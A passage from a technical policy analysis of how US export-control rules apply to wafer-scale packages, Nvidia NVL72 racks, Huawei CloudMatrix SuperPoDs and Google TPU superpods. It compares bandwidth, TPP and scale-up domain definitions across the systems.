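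Each die in a 25-die tile would need to have fewer than 1.2 billion transistors, or be smaller than 12 mm² at the same density. The 800 mm² dies in the earlier example have up to 80 billion each. Slowing the dies down would not help, because speed doesn't affect the transistor count. Whether the tile is one IC or 25 doesn't affect the count either, as long as the tile counts as one package.

But the transistor count matters only for designers that BIS has not approved. Tesla and Cerebras are both approved, along with Nvidia and about 30 others. An approved designer can rely on its own statement of TPP and performance density, but a designer of slow dies for a tile would again have to decide whether to state the TPP of one die or of all 25. The presumption also applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so it does not determine how a later exporter should classify a finished tile.

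On 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to data centers, BIS gave designers in places where advanced chips require a license fewer ways to overcome the presumption (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their ultimate parent companies are based. Under the 2025 text, these designers could use only the transistor count, so the new rule must have restricted that option.

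The change makes approval more valuable. At first, designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries could count as authorized without applying, if they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026. Designers that apply can remain authorized for 180 days after that while BIS considers their applications.

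### Wafer-sized packages after Dojo

In August 2025, xpu.pub reported that Tesla had canceled Dojo. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had admitted in January 2024 that it was a long shot, and the company kept buying Nvidia GPUs. Musk has since spoken of restarting work on a successor.

Even a full Dojo system was modest by the standards of AI training. It filled several cabinets and reached 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops) at 16 bits, or about 1,100 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on almost twice as much computing power.

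The tile's packaging method may matter more than Dojo itself. Clarke reports in *Tesla's Dojo 'training tile' in production at TSMC* that TSMC presented the tile as the first "system-on-wafer" in production. In 2024, TSMC announced a version of this packaging for 2027 that would place HBM on the wafer beside the processors. Dojo's tile had no HBM on the wafer, so interface cards had to supply data from the edge.

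The legal reading would matter more if HBM were added. Under the 2025 foundry text, a package with HBM stays at the limit of 30 billion transistors and does not get the later increases. If the whole wafer is one IC, its memory bandwidth is also summed under the January 2026 rule, as it is for a two-die package.

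## Nvidia NVL72: 72 GPUs joined inside a rack

Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPU packages inside one rack with copper cables. Each package is clearly a separate product, so the legal doubt about Tesla's tile does not apply. But Nvidia advertises the 72 GPUs as a domain that "acts as a single, massive GPU", and a rule on links or cluster size could treat the machine as 72 devices or as one.

### How the rack works

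The GB200 NVL72, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024, uses Blackwell GPUs. It has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays, which hold the chips that direct NVLink traffic. Slides from the Hot Chips (2025) conference show the switch trays between a group of ten compute trays and a group of eight, which presumably keeps the cables short. The trays plug into a backplane at the rear that Nvidia calls the NVLink spine. The spine in the newer Vera Rubin rack has four cartridges holding 5,000 copper cables with a total length of more than two miles, according to Nvidia's post on the Vera Rubin POD.

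Nvidia's introduction to the GB200 gives each GPU 18 NVLink ports of 100 GB/s, counting both directions:

18 × 100 GB/s = 1.8 TB/s per GPU

72 × 1.8 TB/s = 129.6 TB/s per rack

Nvidia rounds the total bandwidth to 130 TB/s. All NVLink traffic goes through the switches, so GPUs in different trays have no direct cable between them. Each of the nine switch trays has 144 ports, two for each GPU. Together the trays have 1,296 ports, one for each of the 18 links on all 72 GPUs. A GPU can split a message across its 18 links, and the switches forward the pieces to the receiver's 18 links. Any two GPUs can exchange data at the full 900 GB/s in each direction, as long as no other GPU is sending to the same receiver.

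The Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, has the same number of trays of each kind, with bandwidth of 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s per rack. Nvidia's NVLink page still gives the older figures of 3.6 TB/s and 260 TB/s, so an exporter who used those would overstate the rack's bandwidth by 20 percent.

### One rack measured at three boundaries

Data leaves the rack over a much slower network. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, an unofficial wiki page, describes Nvidia's reference design for large GB200 systems as using InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second. With one such port per GPU, the whole rack can send:

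72 × 400 Gb/s = 28.8 Tb/s = 3.6 TB/s

Counting both directions, this is 7.2 TB/s, and the NVLink total inside the rack is 18 times as high.

The gap has narrowed since. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, report that the next Blackwell version, the B300, doubled the network speed to 800 gigabits per second. StorageReview (2026) lists the same NVLink speed for the B300's rack as for the GB200's. All figures in the table count both directions:

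| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink at the edge of one GPU package | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink inside the rack, total | 130 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Network links leaving the rack, total | 7.2 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |
| One GPU's share of the links leaving the rack | 0.1 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| Inside total ÷ outside total | 18 | 9 | 6.7 |

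StorageReview's own table misprints the Vera Rubin network speed of 1.6 Tb/s as 1.6 TB/s, which would make the network faster than NVLink.

Nvidia may have raised its Vera Rubin network total from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s in autumn 2026 by counting the BlueField-4, without changing the hardware. Each compute tray holds eight ConnectX-9 network cards, two per GPU, and one BlueField-4, a processor with its own network connection that Nvidia also uses for storage. The increase of 3.6 TB/s works out to 0.2 TB/s per tray, which is what a single 800-gigabit port carries in both directions combined. A rule that measured traffic at the edge of the rack would have to specify whether links to storage count.

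Suppose a new rule set the same limit as the 2022 chip rule, 600 GB/s in both directions. The result depends on where the regulator measures and on what counts as one device:

| Where the rule measures | GB200 | Vera Rubin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of each GPU package | 1,800 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s | Over the limit |
| Edge of the rack, divided by 72 GPUs | 100 GB/s | 450 GB/s | Under the limit |
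| Edge of the rack, with the rack as one device | 7,200 GB/s | 32,400 GB/s | Over the limit |

The first row matches the 2022 rule. Both machines would pass a rule that divided the rack's outside bandwidth among its GPUs, however fast NVLink became. Later machines may not, because each GPU's share of the outside links grew 4.5-fold between the GB200 and Vera Rubin, while NVLink grew by two-thirds. Doubling the network bandwidth again would bring the share to 900 GB/s.

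Bandwidth per GPU does not indicate how many GPUs work together. Nvidia's B200 has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth in both an eight-GPU server and the 72-GPU rack. External bandwidth per GPU doesn't help either, since it is 100 GB/s both in the GB200 rack and in an eight-GPU H100 server with a 400-gigabit card for each GPU. Total internal bandwidth does differ, at 14.4 TB/s for eight B200s and 130 TB/s for 72, but a maker could double the number of GPUs and halve the speed of their links without changing that total.

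Nvidia also designed a version of the GB200 system that spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks of 36. SemiAnalysis describes cables that run across to the neighboring rack, and estimates that the pair draws about 10 kilowatts more than the single rack. If every GPU can use its full NVLink speed to reach the other rack, the cables between them carry up to:

36 × 1.8 TB/s = 64.8 TB/s

Adding 3.6 TB/s for the network gives 68.4 TB/s at the edge of each cabinet, or 1.9 TB/s per GPU. This version would exceed a limit of 600 GB/s per GPU measured at the rack's edge. The single rack has the same 72 GPUs in one domain but would reach only a sixth of the limit.

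The bandwidth inside a rack can also change after delivery. The Vera Rubin rack keeps working when several of its switch trays are missing, a feature Nvidia added for maintenance. If a GB200 rack could run with only two of its nine switch trays, each GPU would have 400 GB/s, the same as an H800, and a customer could add the other seven trays later. Removing trays would not have avoided the 2022 rule, which counted the bandwidth a chip was capable of, regardless of what the maker connected it to.

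### Controlled because of the chip inside

Since the 2023 revision, the NVL72's status under the published US thresholds has depended on the computing power of a single GPU. Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, without sparsity:

35,000 × 4 = 140,000 TPP

The 8-bit figure of 17.5 petaflops gives the same score, which is 29 times the 4,800 threshold. Each Rubin GPU therefore falls in the strict tier of the chip entry, 3A090.a. The compute trays and the rack fall under the computer entry, 4A090, because they contain these GPUs. The rack's total TPP is about 10 million, or 637 H100-equivalents, but this total does not affect the classification.

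A commenter on the 2022 rule objected to this structure, calling 4A090 a "see through" rule like those in US arms regulations, which control a finished product based on its parts. The commenter considered it too broad for civilian products that contain only one controlled chip, and proposed excluding them unless the maker had built in the chip to get around the license requirement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected this in its October 2023 rule, under Topic 25. It argued that without 4A090, companies could evade the chip control by building the chips into larger products. It also denied that the entry was a see-through rule, saying that the computer has its own classification and the chip changes the computer's technical characteristics. In another reply, it limited the entry to general-purpose computers, which excludes machines such as DNA sequencers and network security appliances.

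The argument about evasion is sound. If only loose chips needed a license, a seller could avoid the requirement by mounting a chip on a board and shipping the board. The bureau also argued that the structure was "not new", since exporters already had to work out a processor's Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) to classify a computer. This argument is weaker because APP adds up several processors, while the bureau wrote under Topic 19 that the newer entries depend on "the performance of a single chip".

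A Vera Rubin rack is far above the limits of both kinds. It performs 2,400 teraflops at 64 bits, and at the lower of the two APP weights this gives:

0.3 × 2,400 = 720 weighted teraflops

A commenter in the 2023 document said the APP limit was 29 weighted teraflops and would soon rise to 70. The bureau added a paragraph z to the older computer entry, 4A003, for computers that also meet the 4A090 specifications. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia removed many of the 64-bit units from the B300 to make room for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic, so the APP limit may cover fewer AI machines in future.

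### A rack of chips below the threshold

Because 4A090 does not add up the performance of separate chips, a rack can contain any number of chips that are each below the limit. The table compares two real products with two hypothetical racks, one with 72 of Nvidia's H20s and the other with 256 chips of 1,599 TPP each, just below the floor of 1,600.

| Machine | TPP per chip | Total TPP | H100-equivalents | Under 4A090? |
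|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with one H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 1 | Yes |
| Rack of 72 H20s | 2,368 | 170,496 | 10.8 | No |
| Rack of 256 small chips | 1,599 | 409,344 | 25.9 | No |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 140,000 | 10,080,000 | 637 | Yes |

The rack of small chips has 26 times the computing power of the controlled H100 computer, yet it falls outside 4A090 and would still do so if its links were as fast as an NVL72's. Adding a single H100 would bring the whole rack under 4A090.

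A rack of 256 modest chips is technically realistic. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack joins 256 inference chips with direct copper links. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* that each chip performs 1.2 petaflops at 8 bits, or 9,600 TPP. That exceeds the 4,800 threshold, so this rack is controlled, but a maker could use the same layout for weaker chips.

Cost limits how much a buyer could gain this way. Matching one Vera Rubin NVL72 would take about 6,300 of the small chips, or 25 racks of 256, with many more packages, cables and switch ports. The gap is more useful for running models than for training them, because inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The 72 H20s count as only 10.8 H100s by TPP but have as much memory bandwidth as 86 H100s.

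The parts that join separate GPUs into one machine are also harder to control through 4A090. A switch tray contains no GPU, and the bureau wrote in 2023 that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer. NVLink switches do perform some arithmetic. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) puts the rate at 130 teraflops, apparently for all nine trays. Even if this were 64-bit arithmetic, each tray would have a TPP of only about 920. Switch trays shipped separately therefore seem to fall outside 4A090, although the less strict chip entry, 3A991.p, could cover the switch chips because of their transfer rate. The spine has no processor, and the older supercomputer entry exempts internal backplanes.

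BIS does not appear to have published a classification of the NVL72 or its switch trays, so these results are readings of the rules.

### Domains larger than 72 GPUs

Nvidia plans to connect far more GPUs over NVLink. When it introduced Blackwell's version of NVLink, it said the link could join up to 576 GPUs, and it has since built a working prototype of that size, called Polyphe, from GB200 racks. For Rubin Ultra, the next GPU, Nvidia announced three sizes in its post on the Vera Rubin POD: 72 or 144 GPUs in one rack, and 576 across eight racks. For the following generation, Feynman, eight larger racks would later join 1,152 GPUs. Both eight-rack systems would use optical links between racks.

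The 144-GPU version needs a new rack called Kyber. In his 2026 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that copper cables have a limited reach. Kyber replaces them with a midplane, a circuit board that takes compute blades on the front and switches on the back.

Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build the 576-GPU system only in small numbers for testing. They also listed a 288-GPU version, in which copper would connect two Kyber racks. These plans may have slipped. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis as saying that problems with the midplane caused the delay and that a stopgap design was cancelled after customers objected. Nvidia insisted later that month that its roadmap was "intact", but did not address the reported delay, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov,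 2026).

A bandwidth limit measured at the edge of the cabinet would exclude NVLink traffic in a single NVL72 but count some of it in the multi-rack systems, where NVLink traffic crosses that edge.

### What Nvidia calls a GPU

A limit on the number of GPUs in a domain avoids the problem of where to measure bandwidth, but it needs a stable definition of a GPU, and Nvidia has changed its definition twice.

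The "72" in GB200 NVL72 is the number of Blackwell packages, each of which contains two large dies. In March 2025, Huang announced that Nvidia would count dies instead from the Rubin generation onward, so the Vera Rubin rack, which also has 72 two-die packages, became the NVL144. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* quotes the explanation that "Blackwell was named wrong", and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reports that Huang apologized on stage for the change.

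By early 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages and calling the rack the NVL72. Nvidia called this a "branding change" in an editor's note on its blog. The same blog post still lists Kyber with 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, which is the number of dies. According to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026), this figure came from 144 packages with four compute dies each.

Nvidia then reused the old names for bigger machines:

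| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One Vera Rubin rack with 72 packages | One Kyber rack with 144 packages |
| NVL576 | One Kyber rack with 144 packages | Eight racks with 576 packages |
| NVL1152 | A possible Kyber version with 288 packages | Eight Kyber racks with 1,152 packages |

Patel and colleagues gave NVL1152 its 2025 meaning after seeing signs of such a version in Nvidia's supply chain. The number of packages quadrupled for the two larger names.

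If a regulator in 2025 had capped domains at 144 GPUs to allow the Vera Rubin rack, and had let the manufacturer define a GPU, the cap would have allowed 72 packages with 144 compute dies. After Nvidia returned to counting packages, the same cap would allow a Kyber rack with 144 packages. If Rubin Ultra keeps the four compute dies per package that Nvidia announced in 2025, that rack would contain 576 compute dies, four times as many as the regulator intended. A cap of 100 GPUs would have excluded the Vera Rubin rack in 2025, when Nvidia counted dies, and allowed the same hardware in 2026, when it counted packages.

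Writing "dies" or "chips" into the rule would not settle the matter without further definitions. Patel and colleagues describe a Rubin package as having two compute dies and two smaller dies for input and output, plus eight stacks of memory. That makes 12 parts, which matches the 12 "chips" that Nvidia's specification table lists for one Rubin GPU. The 72 GPUs in a rack can therefore count as several different numbers:

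| What the rule counts | Per Rubin GPU | In 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 1 | 72 |
| Compute dies | 2 | 144 |
| All logic dies | 4 | 288 |
| Chips, including memory stacks | 12 | 864 |

Packages are the easiest of these to count in an inspection, but a maker can change the number of packages without changing the number of compute dies. In 2025, Patel and colleagues described a planned B300 server with 16 single-die packages in place of eight two-die packages. A cap of ten packages would allow only the eight-package server, even though the dies in the 16-package server are less closely connected because they lack the fast link between two dies in one package.

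## Huawei CloudMatrix 384 and Google TPU pods: linked systems larger than a rack

An NVL72 fits one scale-up domain into one rack, so it counts as one unit whether a rule counts racks or domains. Huawei and Google build domains that span many racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 processors across 16 racks, and Google links 9,600 of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) in what it calls a superpod.

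### How CloudMatrix 384 joins its chips

The system's processor is the Ascend 910C, a package with two large dies. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes nodes of eight 910Cs and four CPUs, with 48 nodes in 12 compute racks and four more racks that contain only switches.

Huawei's own network, the Unified Bus (UB), has two levels of switches. Each node carries seven switch chips, each with 16 links to the switch racks, for a total of 112 links per node. The switch racks hold 112 larger switch chips with 48 ports each, one port for every node. A node's outgoing links have as much total bandwidth as the UB network inside it, so they don't create a bottleneck.

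Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3 percent lower between nodes than within a node, and that the delay is less than 1 microsecond longer. In DeepSeek's H800 cluster, bandwidth was three-quarters lower between servers than within a server.

Copper cables can't carry signals this fast across 16 racks, so Huawei uses optical links. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back at 400 gigabits per second. They also give a figure of 14 transceivers per chip, presumably those of the UB network. A link needs one at each end, so 14 make seven links:

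7 × 400 Gb/s = 2.8 Tb/s = 350 GB/s per chip in each direction

By this estimate, each chip has 700 GB/s of bandwidth counting both directions, well under half of a GB200 GPU's 1,800 GB/s. The 384 chips together have 269 TB/s, about twice the GB200 rack's 130 TB/s.

Nvidia announced a similar 256-GPU system earlier, in 2022, which also needed optical links and two levels of switches. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because it cost too much, used too much power and was unreliable.

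### More chips in place of better ones

Patel and colleagues put CloudMatrix 384 at 300 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* gives the GB200's speed and the power figures for both systems.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Petaflops per chip at 16 bits | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
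| Total petaflops at 16 bits | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Petaflops per kilowatt | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.43 |

Huawei thus gets two-thirds more computing power from chips less than a third as fast, but uses more electricity. Patel and colleagues think China can accept this because it has plenty of electricity and is short of advanced chips.

The chip's TPP follows from results that Zuo and colleagues published. They report 1,943 tokens per second per chip, or 1.29 for each trillion operations per second of 8-bit computing speed:

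1,943 ÷ 1.29 × 8 ≈ 12,050 TPP

Each chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is equivalent to about three-quarters of an H100. The whole system comes to 292 H100-equivalents, compared with 182 for the GB200 rack. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 reaches 637 in a single rack.

Extra chips help only if they can work on the same job. In Huawei's test, one copy of DeepSeek's R1 model ran on 160 chips, with one expert on each of their 320 dies. This setup produced the 1,943 tokens per second per chip, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds between tokens. Published results for the same model are 2,172 tokens per second on an H100, and 1,850 and 2,325 on an H800.

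Zuo and colleagues divide these results by each chip's peak computing speed and conclude that their system is the most efficient. This method favors the Ascend, because generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the Ascend has nearly as much of it as the H100. *StrataCL* (2026) lists the Ascend's bandwidth as 1.6 TB/s per die, or 3.2 TB/s per chip. Per terabyte of memory bandwidth, the Ascend produces about 607 tokens and the H100 about 648. Huawei's test also handled fewer requests at a time than the H100 test, which lowers its result somewhat, so the two chips are probably close in efficiency.

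Other measurements isolate the network. After the experts have processed their tokens, the dies must send the results back to where each token came from. A node has 16 dies, so the last two rows involve several nodes:

| Processors exchanging results | CloudMatrix, per die | H800 over its server network, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 131 GB/s | 46 GB/s |
| 16 | 117 GB/s | 44 GB/s |
| 32 | 105 GB/s | 41 GB/s |
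| 256 | 103 GB/s | 40 GB/s |

Sending tokens to the experts is slower. Bandwidth falls from 71 GB/s with eight dies to 54 GB/s with 256, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to their software.

They also tested the effect of faster links on the same chips. A chip can skip processing part of a prompt if it fetches stored results from an earlier request. Fetching them over UB instead of the ordinary data-center network made prompt processing up to 1.52 times as fast. This gain is for one task, but it was measured, unlike Nvidia's projections for its own switches.

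Huawei's cloud division uses the system as one machine. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) reports running a DeepSeek model on all 768 dies, with 288 holding experts and 480 doing the rest of the work. Any chip can read any other chip's memory, and the team calls the 48 servers "a single scale-up domain".

### Later SuperPoDs

Huawei's name for such a system is SuperPoD. Computer Weekly's *Huawei unveils interconnects to address large scale AI infrastructure bottlenecks* reports the definition that deputy chairman Eric Xu gave, "a single logical machine" made of several physical ones. The systems differ a great deal in how far they have got:

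| System | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3, the hardware of CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | More than 1,000 deployed by September 2026 |
| Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 | In commercial use by September 2026, sizes not stated |
| Ascend 960 system | 4,096 | Announced, with chips planned for 2027 |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 | Announced in 2025 |

The deployment figures in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) are Huawei's own and are consistent with the company's earlier count of more than 300 shipped in 2025.

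A full Atlas 950 would have 128 compute cabinets and 32 communication cabinets and occupy about 1,000 square meters, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. In July 2026, Huawei exhibited a machine an eighth of that size in Shanghai, with 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets, according to Tao (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. Links are electrical inside a cabinet and optical between cabinets.

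Huawei's specification sheet lists 31.1 petaflops at 16 bits for a cabinet of 64 chips:

31,100 ÷ 64 × 16 = 7,775 TPP per chip

This is less than two-thirds of the 910C's score. But link bandwidth rose to as much as 1.68 TB/s per chip in both directions, more than double the estimate for the 910C and nearly equal to that of a GB200 GPU. A full Atlas 950 would have about 4,000 H100-equivalents. The version in Shanghai had about 500, fewer than one Vera Rubin rack.

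The 4,096-chip system would match the full Atlas 950's 8 exaflops at 8-bit precision with half as many chips. It uses near-packaged optics (NPO), which put the optical parts next to the processor instead of in plug-in modules. Huawei expects 5,500 NPO units to replace 40,000 plug-in modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a CloudMatrix 384 consumes. It is unclear whether this system replaces the 15,488-chip plan.

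### Google's grid of 9,600 chips

In April 2026, Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for running models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the 8t at 12.6 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, or 50,400 TPP. A superpod of 9,600 chips has the computing power of about 30,600 H100s, or 48 Vera Rubin racks. Wccftech's *Google Next Gen Ironwood TPU Superpod* gives 64 chips per rack for the previous generation, Ironwood. At that density, the new superpod would fill 150 racks.

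The 8t chips form a three-dimensional grid called a torus. Each chip has direct links to six neighbors, one on either side in each dimension, and the last chip in every row links back to the first. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips between. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest trip goes halfway around each ring:

8 ÷ 2 + 8 ÷ 2 + 16 ÷ 2 = 16 steps

Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives the 8i's link bandwidth as 19.2 Tb/s, or 2.4 TB/s, double the previous generation's. The 8t's bandwidth also doubled, so it is presumably the same. If this figure counts both directions, each of the six links carries 0.4 TB/s.

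A chip can thus exchange data with its neighbors about as fast as a Rubin GPU can over NVLink, but the grid is far weaker over long distances. Suppose a superpod measures 20 × 20 × 24 chips. A cut across the middle of its long side goes through 400 rings at two points each:

800 × 0.4 TB/s = 320 TB/s

The same cut through a Vera Rubin NVL72 gives 108 TB/s for only 72 chips. Dividing by the number of chips makes the systems comparable:

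| Network | Bandwidth across the middle, per chip |
|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,500 GB/s |
| CloudMatrix 384 (estimate) | 350 GB/s |
| TPU 8t superpod (estimate) | 33 GB/s |
| Virgo, Google's scale-out network | 44 GB/s |

Virgo connects more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, with up to 47 petabits per second of bandwidth between the two halves of the network. By this measure, the fast links inside Google's superpod are no better than the nominally slower network outside it. They still help in training because engineers can place closely related work on neighboring chips, as they do on a Cerebras wafer.

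This makes it hard to define a domain. In an NVL72 or a CloudMatrix, the chips on the switch network can all exchange data at close to full speed, and the domain ends where that network ends. A rule written with switches in mind could give very different answers for the torus:

- If a domain contains only chips with direct links to each other, no group is larger than a few chips.
- If it contains every chip that an unbroken chain of fast links can reach, it has 9,600.
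- If all its chips must be able to exchange data with distant partners at full speed at the same time, the superpod fails, although two distant chips could do so while the rest were idle.

In his *TPU Rack Overview* slides, Makhija (2025) uses the second definition for Ironwood. He calls the links between chips the scale-up network of a superpod, and says ordinary network cards carry traffic between superpods. The second definition is also the most sensible one for a regulator, since one training program can use the whole grid.

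The 8i is laid out differently, with four chips to a tray, eight trays to a group and 36 groups to a pod. In a system of 1,024 chips, no chip is more than seven steps from any other. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to reach any other, perform worse on a torus because of its long paths. The pod has room for 1,152 chips but at most 1,024 are active, so a cap on chips would have to specify which number applies. ServeTheHome reports that the 8i also supports other layouts. The optical switches between groups can change which chips connect, so an accurate count of the domain may not stay accurate.

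### Why the rack fails as a unit

A rack is easy for an inspector to identify, but it has no fixed relation to computing power or to how many chips work together.

| System | Racks with AI chips | H100-equivalents per such rack | Scale-up domains | H100-equivalents per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1 | 182 | 1 | 182 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1 | 637 | 1 | 637 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 12 | 24 | 1 | 292 |
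| Atlas 950, full size | 128 | 31 | 1 | about 4,000 |
| TPU 8t superpod | about 150 | 204 | 1 | about 30,600 |

Under a ten-rack limit, a buyer could install ten Vera Rubin NVL72s, with 6,370 H100-equivalents in total, but not a single CloudMatrix 384, which has 292 H100-equivalents and counts as 12 racks, or 16 with its switches. A limit of 100 H100-equivalents per rack would produce the opposite error, prohibiting every NVL72 but allowing a full Atlas 950, whose 8,192 chips form one domain.

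If bandwidth is measured at the rack's edge, CloudMatrix would exceed the limit of 600 GB/s per chip, which the GB200 NVL72 stays within. CloudMatrix has about 700 GB/s per chip there, because its UB traffic has to leave the rack to reach the switches.

Rack density depends largely on power and cooling. Huawei also showed a 96-chip system, the Atlas 850E, that fits standard cabinets in air-cooled data centers. A maker facing a limit per rack could likewise spread its chips over more cabinets, but the links would be longer. CloudMatrix shows that the drawbacks of longer links are tolerable, and near-packaged optics should reduce those drawbacks.

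Under a cap per scale-up domain, one NVL72 and one CloudMatrix each count as one unit, which matches how people use them. A TPU superpod also counts as one unit, although it has 168 times the computing power of a GB200 rack. The domain is a better boundary than the rack, but a rule would still have to measure the computing power inside each domain.

### Hardware designed in China

The Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, well above the 4,800 threshold of the strict US tier, 3A090.a. That matters little in practice when a Chinese company designs the chip and installs the finished system in China, because the seller has no reason to apply for a US license. US controls mainly affect what Huawei has to buy from others.

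In April 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC had made the dies in the vast majority of 910Cs, and that Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. They estimated that TSMC had supplied enough dies for 800,000 of the older 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. The January 2025 foundry rule targets this kind of indirect purchase.

Samsung had supplied the memory. The US ban on selling China high-bandwidth memory covers loose stacks but not stacks already packaged with a slow enough processor. Patel and colleagues describe a supply chain in which stacks are attached to a cheap logic die, shipped legally as a package and then desoldered by the buyer. They also expected SMIC, China's largest foundry, to make many more Ascend dies itself, which would weaken American influence over the supply.

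Uko (2026), in *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, reports that Huawei plans to sell its Atlas SuperPoDs in South Korea, and Techzine reports the same for Europe. Huawei's Ascend 950 cloud service is due to open to customers worldwide on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). If only the United States capped the size of a scale-up domain, a South Korean customer who wanted a larger one could buy from Huawei.

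## Rules that count computing power across a cluster

A scale-up domain can fill one rack, like Nvidia's NVL72, or about 150, like Google's TPU superpod. Any rule that adds up computing power therefore has to define which machines belong together. US rules and proposals since 2022 have done so in four ways:

| Rule | What it adds up | What joins the machines | Boundary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
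| "Supercomputer" definition (2022) | Petaflops at 64 or 32 bits | Forming one "system" | 41,600 cubic feet | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Operations per second | Networking above 100 Gbit/s | One data center | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal (2024) | Operations per second, without sparsity | Networking above 300 Gbit/s | Wherever the fast links end | Not final when the order fell |
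| Remote-access rule (2026) | TPP available to certain foreign customers | Standing in one data center or in linked ones | One site, or all linked sites | In force |

### Petaflops in a fixed volume

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license for many goods if the seller knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A note to the definition gives the example of racks measuring 4 × 4 × 6.5 feet, 400 of which fit in that volume.

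The definition does not specify a link speed. Another note describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of "closely coupled" cores working in parallel, but does not explain how close the coupling must be.

Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 67 teraflops at 64 bits, and a GB200 NVL72 has about 2,880 teraflops:

100,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 1,493 H100s

100,000 ÷ 2,880 ≈ 35 racks

Cerebras advertises no 64-bit speed for its WSE-3 wafer, so only the 32-bit limit could apply. If each of the 900,000 cores completes one 32-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle at 1.1 GHz, a wafer performs at about 2 petaflops, and about 100 wafers would reach the limit.

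Volume is easy to measure, but an owner can change it. A builder could stay below 100 petaflops by putting no more than 34 GB200 racks in each 41,600 cubic feet. Each rack would then need about 1,224 cubic feet, nearly 12 times its own volume. This would waste a lot of floor space and require longer cables, but a determined buyer could accept both, as Huawei does with CloudMatrix.

The bigger problem for AI is the choice of number formats. The Institute for Progress thought that DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s probably broke the supercomputer limit. Nvidia cut the H800's 64-bit speed to almost nothing, so the answer depends on the 32-bit test. If the chip kept the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed of 67 teraflops, the cluster is below the limit:

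2,048 × 67 = 137,216 teraflops, or 137 petaflops

But the same chips also have a format called TF32, which stores numbers in 32 bits and rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. In that format an H100 reaches about 495 teraflops, and 2,048 of them would have 1,013 petaflops, five times the limit. The definition refers only to "single-precision (32-bit)" petaflops. The lower figure seems to fit this wording better, because TF32 is less precise than a true 32-bit format.

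### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required owners of large computing clusters in the United States to tell the government where the clusters were and how powerful they were. It did not restrict them. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- Its machines stood in a single data center.
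- Data center networking of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively".
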